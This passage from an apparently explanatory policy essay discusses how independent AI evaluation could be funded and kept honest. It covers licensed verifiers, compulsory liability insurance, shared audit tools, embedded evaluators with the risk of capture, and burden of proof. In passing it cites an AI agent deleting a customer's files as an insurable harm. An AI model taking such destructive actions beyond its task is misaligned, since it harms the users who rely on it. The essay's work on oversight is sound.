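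Competition may encourage verifiers to be lenient. If five licensed verifiers offer similar certificates, a developer has good reason to choose whichever asks for the fewest changes. AI Frontiers makes this objection to letting developers select and pay the organisations that certify them.

The usual answer is that a verifier caught approving dangerous models would lose its licence and all its clients, so L would be very large. But Arthur Andersen and Gujarat's auditors faced the same threat, and it did not deter them. The answer would be more convincing if the government also re-checked a random sample of verifiers' work. Fathom wants rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks. A government could also keep the licences but assign verifiers to developers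 itself, which would make the system much more like the clearinghouse.

### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy insurance against the harm their models cause. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, whereas a lenient verifier keeps its fee unless it is caught. A developer could still shop around for a cheap policy, but the insurer would be risking its own money.

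Insurers can't yet price these risks well, and their policies will limit how much they pay. Suppose a developer's models have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. A test that halved the chance of disaster would, on average, save society $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000. The insurer would therefore spend far too little on preventing the worst outcomes.

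Governments could raise the limit by making all developers contribute to claims that exceed one company's cover, as American nuclear operators must. That would also give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. Insurance should work better for smaller and more frequent losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. For catastrophes, it would probably have to supplement compulsory audits. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, so a law requiring developers to buy cover might also have to ensure that it is available.

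### Does the money pay for shared tools?

All four schemes could pay for audits, but paying for each audit separately may leave nobody willing to build a shared tool. Suppose a fund commissions 40 audits over two years from five auditors and reimburses only the cost of carrying out each one. An auditor that builds the tool in the worked example would receive $70,000 per audit and never recover the $3 million it spent building and maintaining the tool.

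With a flat fee of $300,000 per audit, an auditor that built a tool would keep the $230,000 the tool saves each time, so the tool would pay for itself at the 14th audit. But if the fund assigns the 40 audits at random among five auditors, each gets eight on average. Each auditor's chance of getting at least 14 is about 2%, so none of them has a good reason to build the tool. Random assignment helped make auditors in Gujarat more honest, but it makes investing in better methods harder for AI auditors.

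The fund can avoid this by paying for the tool separately. It could spend $3 million on a tool for all five auditors to share and then pay $70,000 for each audit, for a total of $5.8 million. Forty hand audits would cost $12 million. If each audit also needed $150,000 of expert follow-up, the total would rise to $11.8 million. The tool would then save only $200,000, and the main reason to buy it would be to find more faults. The five auditors would also share the tool's blind spots, so some of the follow-up should use other methods.

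| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does the money cover shared tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by a formula | Only if the fund sets some aside, since the plan is to pay for assessments |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating developers, through fees | Possibly, since the plan includes support for new auditors |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Only if a verifier expects enough audits to recover the cost |
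| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if it requires an audit | Developers, through premiums | Yes, if an insurer covers enough developers |

The fund and the clearinghouse are in the best position to buy tools because they would know roughly how many audits to expect, while a verifier would have to guess how many clients it will win. A verifier could license its tool to other verifiers, but it might prefer to keep an advantage over them.

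The more developers an insurer covers, the more it would be willing to pay for a tool. In the example above, a tool that halved the chance of disaster would save the insurer $500,000 a year for each developer. The tool costs an average of $1.5 million a year over its two-year life, so it would be worth building for an insurer with at least four such clients. Insurers could also share the cost, as American car insurers do for crash tests.

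Commercial insurers will probably start by covering more ordinary risks, since that coverage has more buyers. Desai describes a new service from the main American accountants' association and an AI insurance company that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have begun to write their own rules for independence. METR, Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and several other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets out terms for credible evaluations, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

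In September 2026, after several AI executives called for evaluators to work inside their companies, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter covers five areas:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, who should have editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.
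- **Different viewpoints.** Each developer should have several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and publish their findings, after redactions for limited reasons such as security and privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report.
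- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors can see, with exceptions for customers' data.

Transluce's project at OpenAI meets the conditions on payment and editorial control but not the one on access, because OpenAI decides what the team can see. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, as did the heads of AVERI, FAR.AI and Meridian Labs. Their organisations could gain work if developers accepted the letter's conditions, though these would also restrict how the organisations earn money.

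Even with the ban on payment that depends on findings, a developer can reward an auditor for good news if it can decide whether to renew the contract. Most of Gujarat's factories could have paid a fixed fee in advance and still hired a different auditor the following year. The AI Evaluator Forum recognises this problem by asking for protected funding. The letter doesn't say who should provide the money, but a pooled fund or clearinghouse could.

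Embedding evaluators also creates a risk of cultural capture, in which they gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal or worth worrying about. They share its offices, depend on its staff for explanations, and may have friends there, own its shares or hope to work there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

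A company can have even more influence over the people who assess its products when it also employs them, as Boeing did. The US aviation regulator let some of Boeing's staff certify aircraft on its behalf, and the company itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of these staff reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

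Embedded AI evaluators are more independent than this because somebody else employs them. The Gujarat results are also encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. Apollo Research's team will work with OpenAI for four months, which gives it more time to find problems but also to start seeing them as normal.

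Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Rotating audit teams regularly would also help, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems, which makes every audit more like a hand audit. A compromise would be to keep a team for a year or two and have a second organisation review a sample of its evidence. The reviewers wouldn't need to know every system to notice that the team had stopped asking difficult questions.

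### Who has to prove what?

Some critics think better payment schemes would not fix a more basic problem. Under most evaluation regimes, a developer can release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. These critics want developers to have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. For example, Apollo Research had too little time to reach a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway, as it could have after a favorable assessment.

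The difference matters even if the auditor is honest. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in ten has a serious fault and an audit finds 80% of these faults. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a serious fault is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If the developer had to show that the chance of a serious fault after a clean result was below 1%, the audit wouldn't be good enough, because it would have to find about 91% of serious faults. Under the usual rule, an audit that finds only 50% lets more models through, even though the chance of a serious fault after a clean result is then 5.3%.

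Audits can also give developers legal protection that they haven't earned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm.

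Defenders of evaluations can reply that nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Requiring proof now might therefore stop all new releases. Some critics would welcome that, but others might accept a compromise in which developers must meet higher standards as models become more capable.

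Shifting the burden of proof would also change who wants better tools. At present, a tool that finds more faults can cost a developer money through delays and bad publicity. If developers couldn't release a model without strong evidence of safety, they would have a reason to pay for the tool even if it saved them nothing on hand audits. But they would also want the tool that was easiest to pass, so someone else would still have to choose which tools count as evidence.
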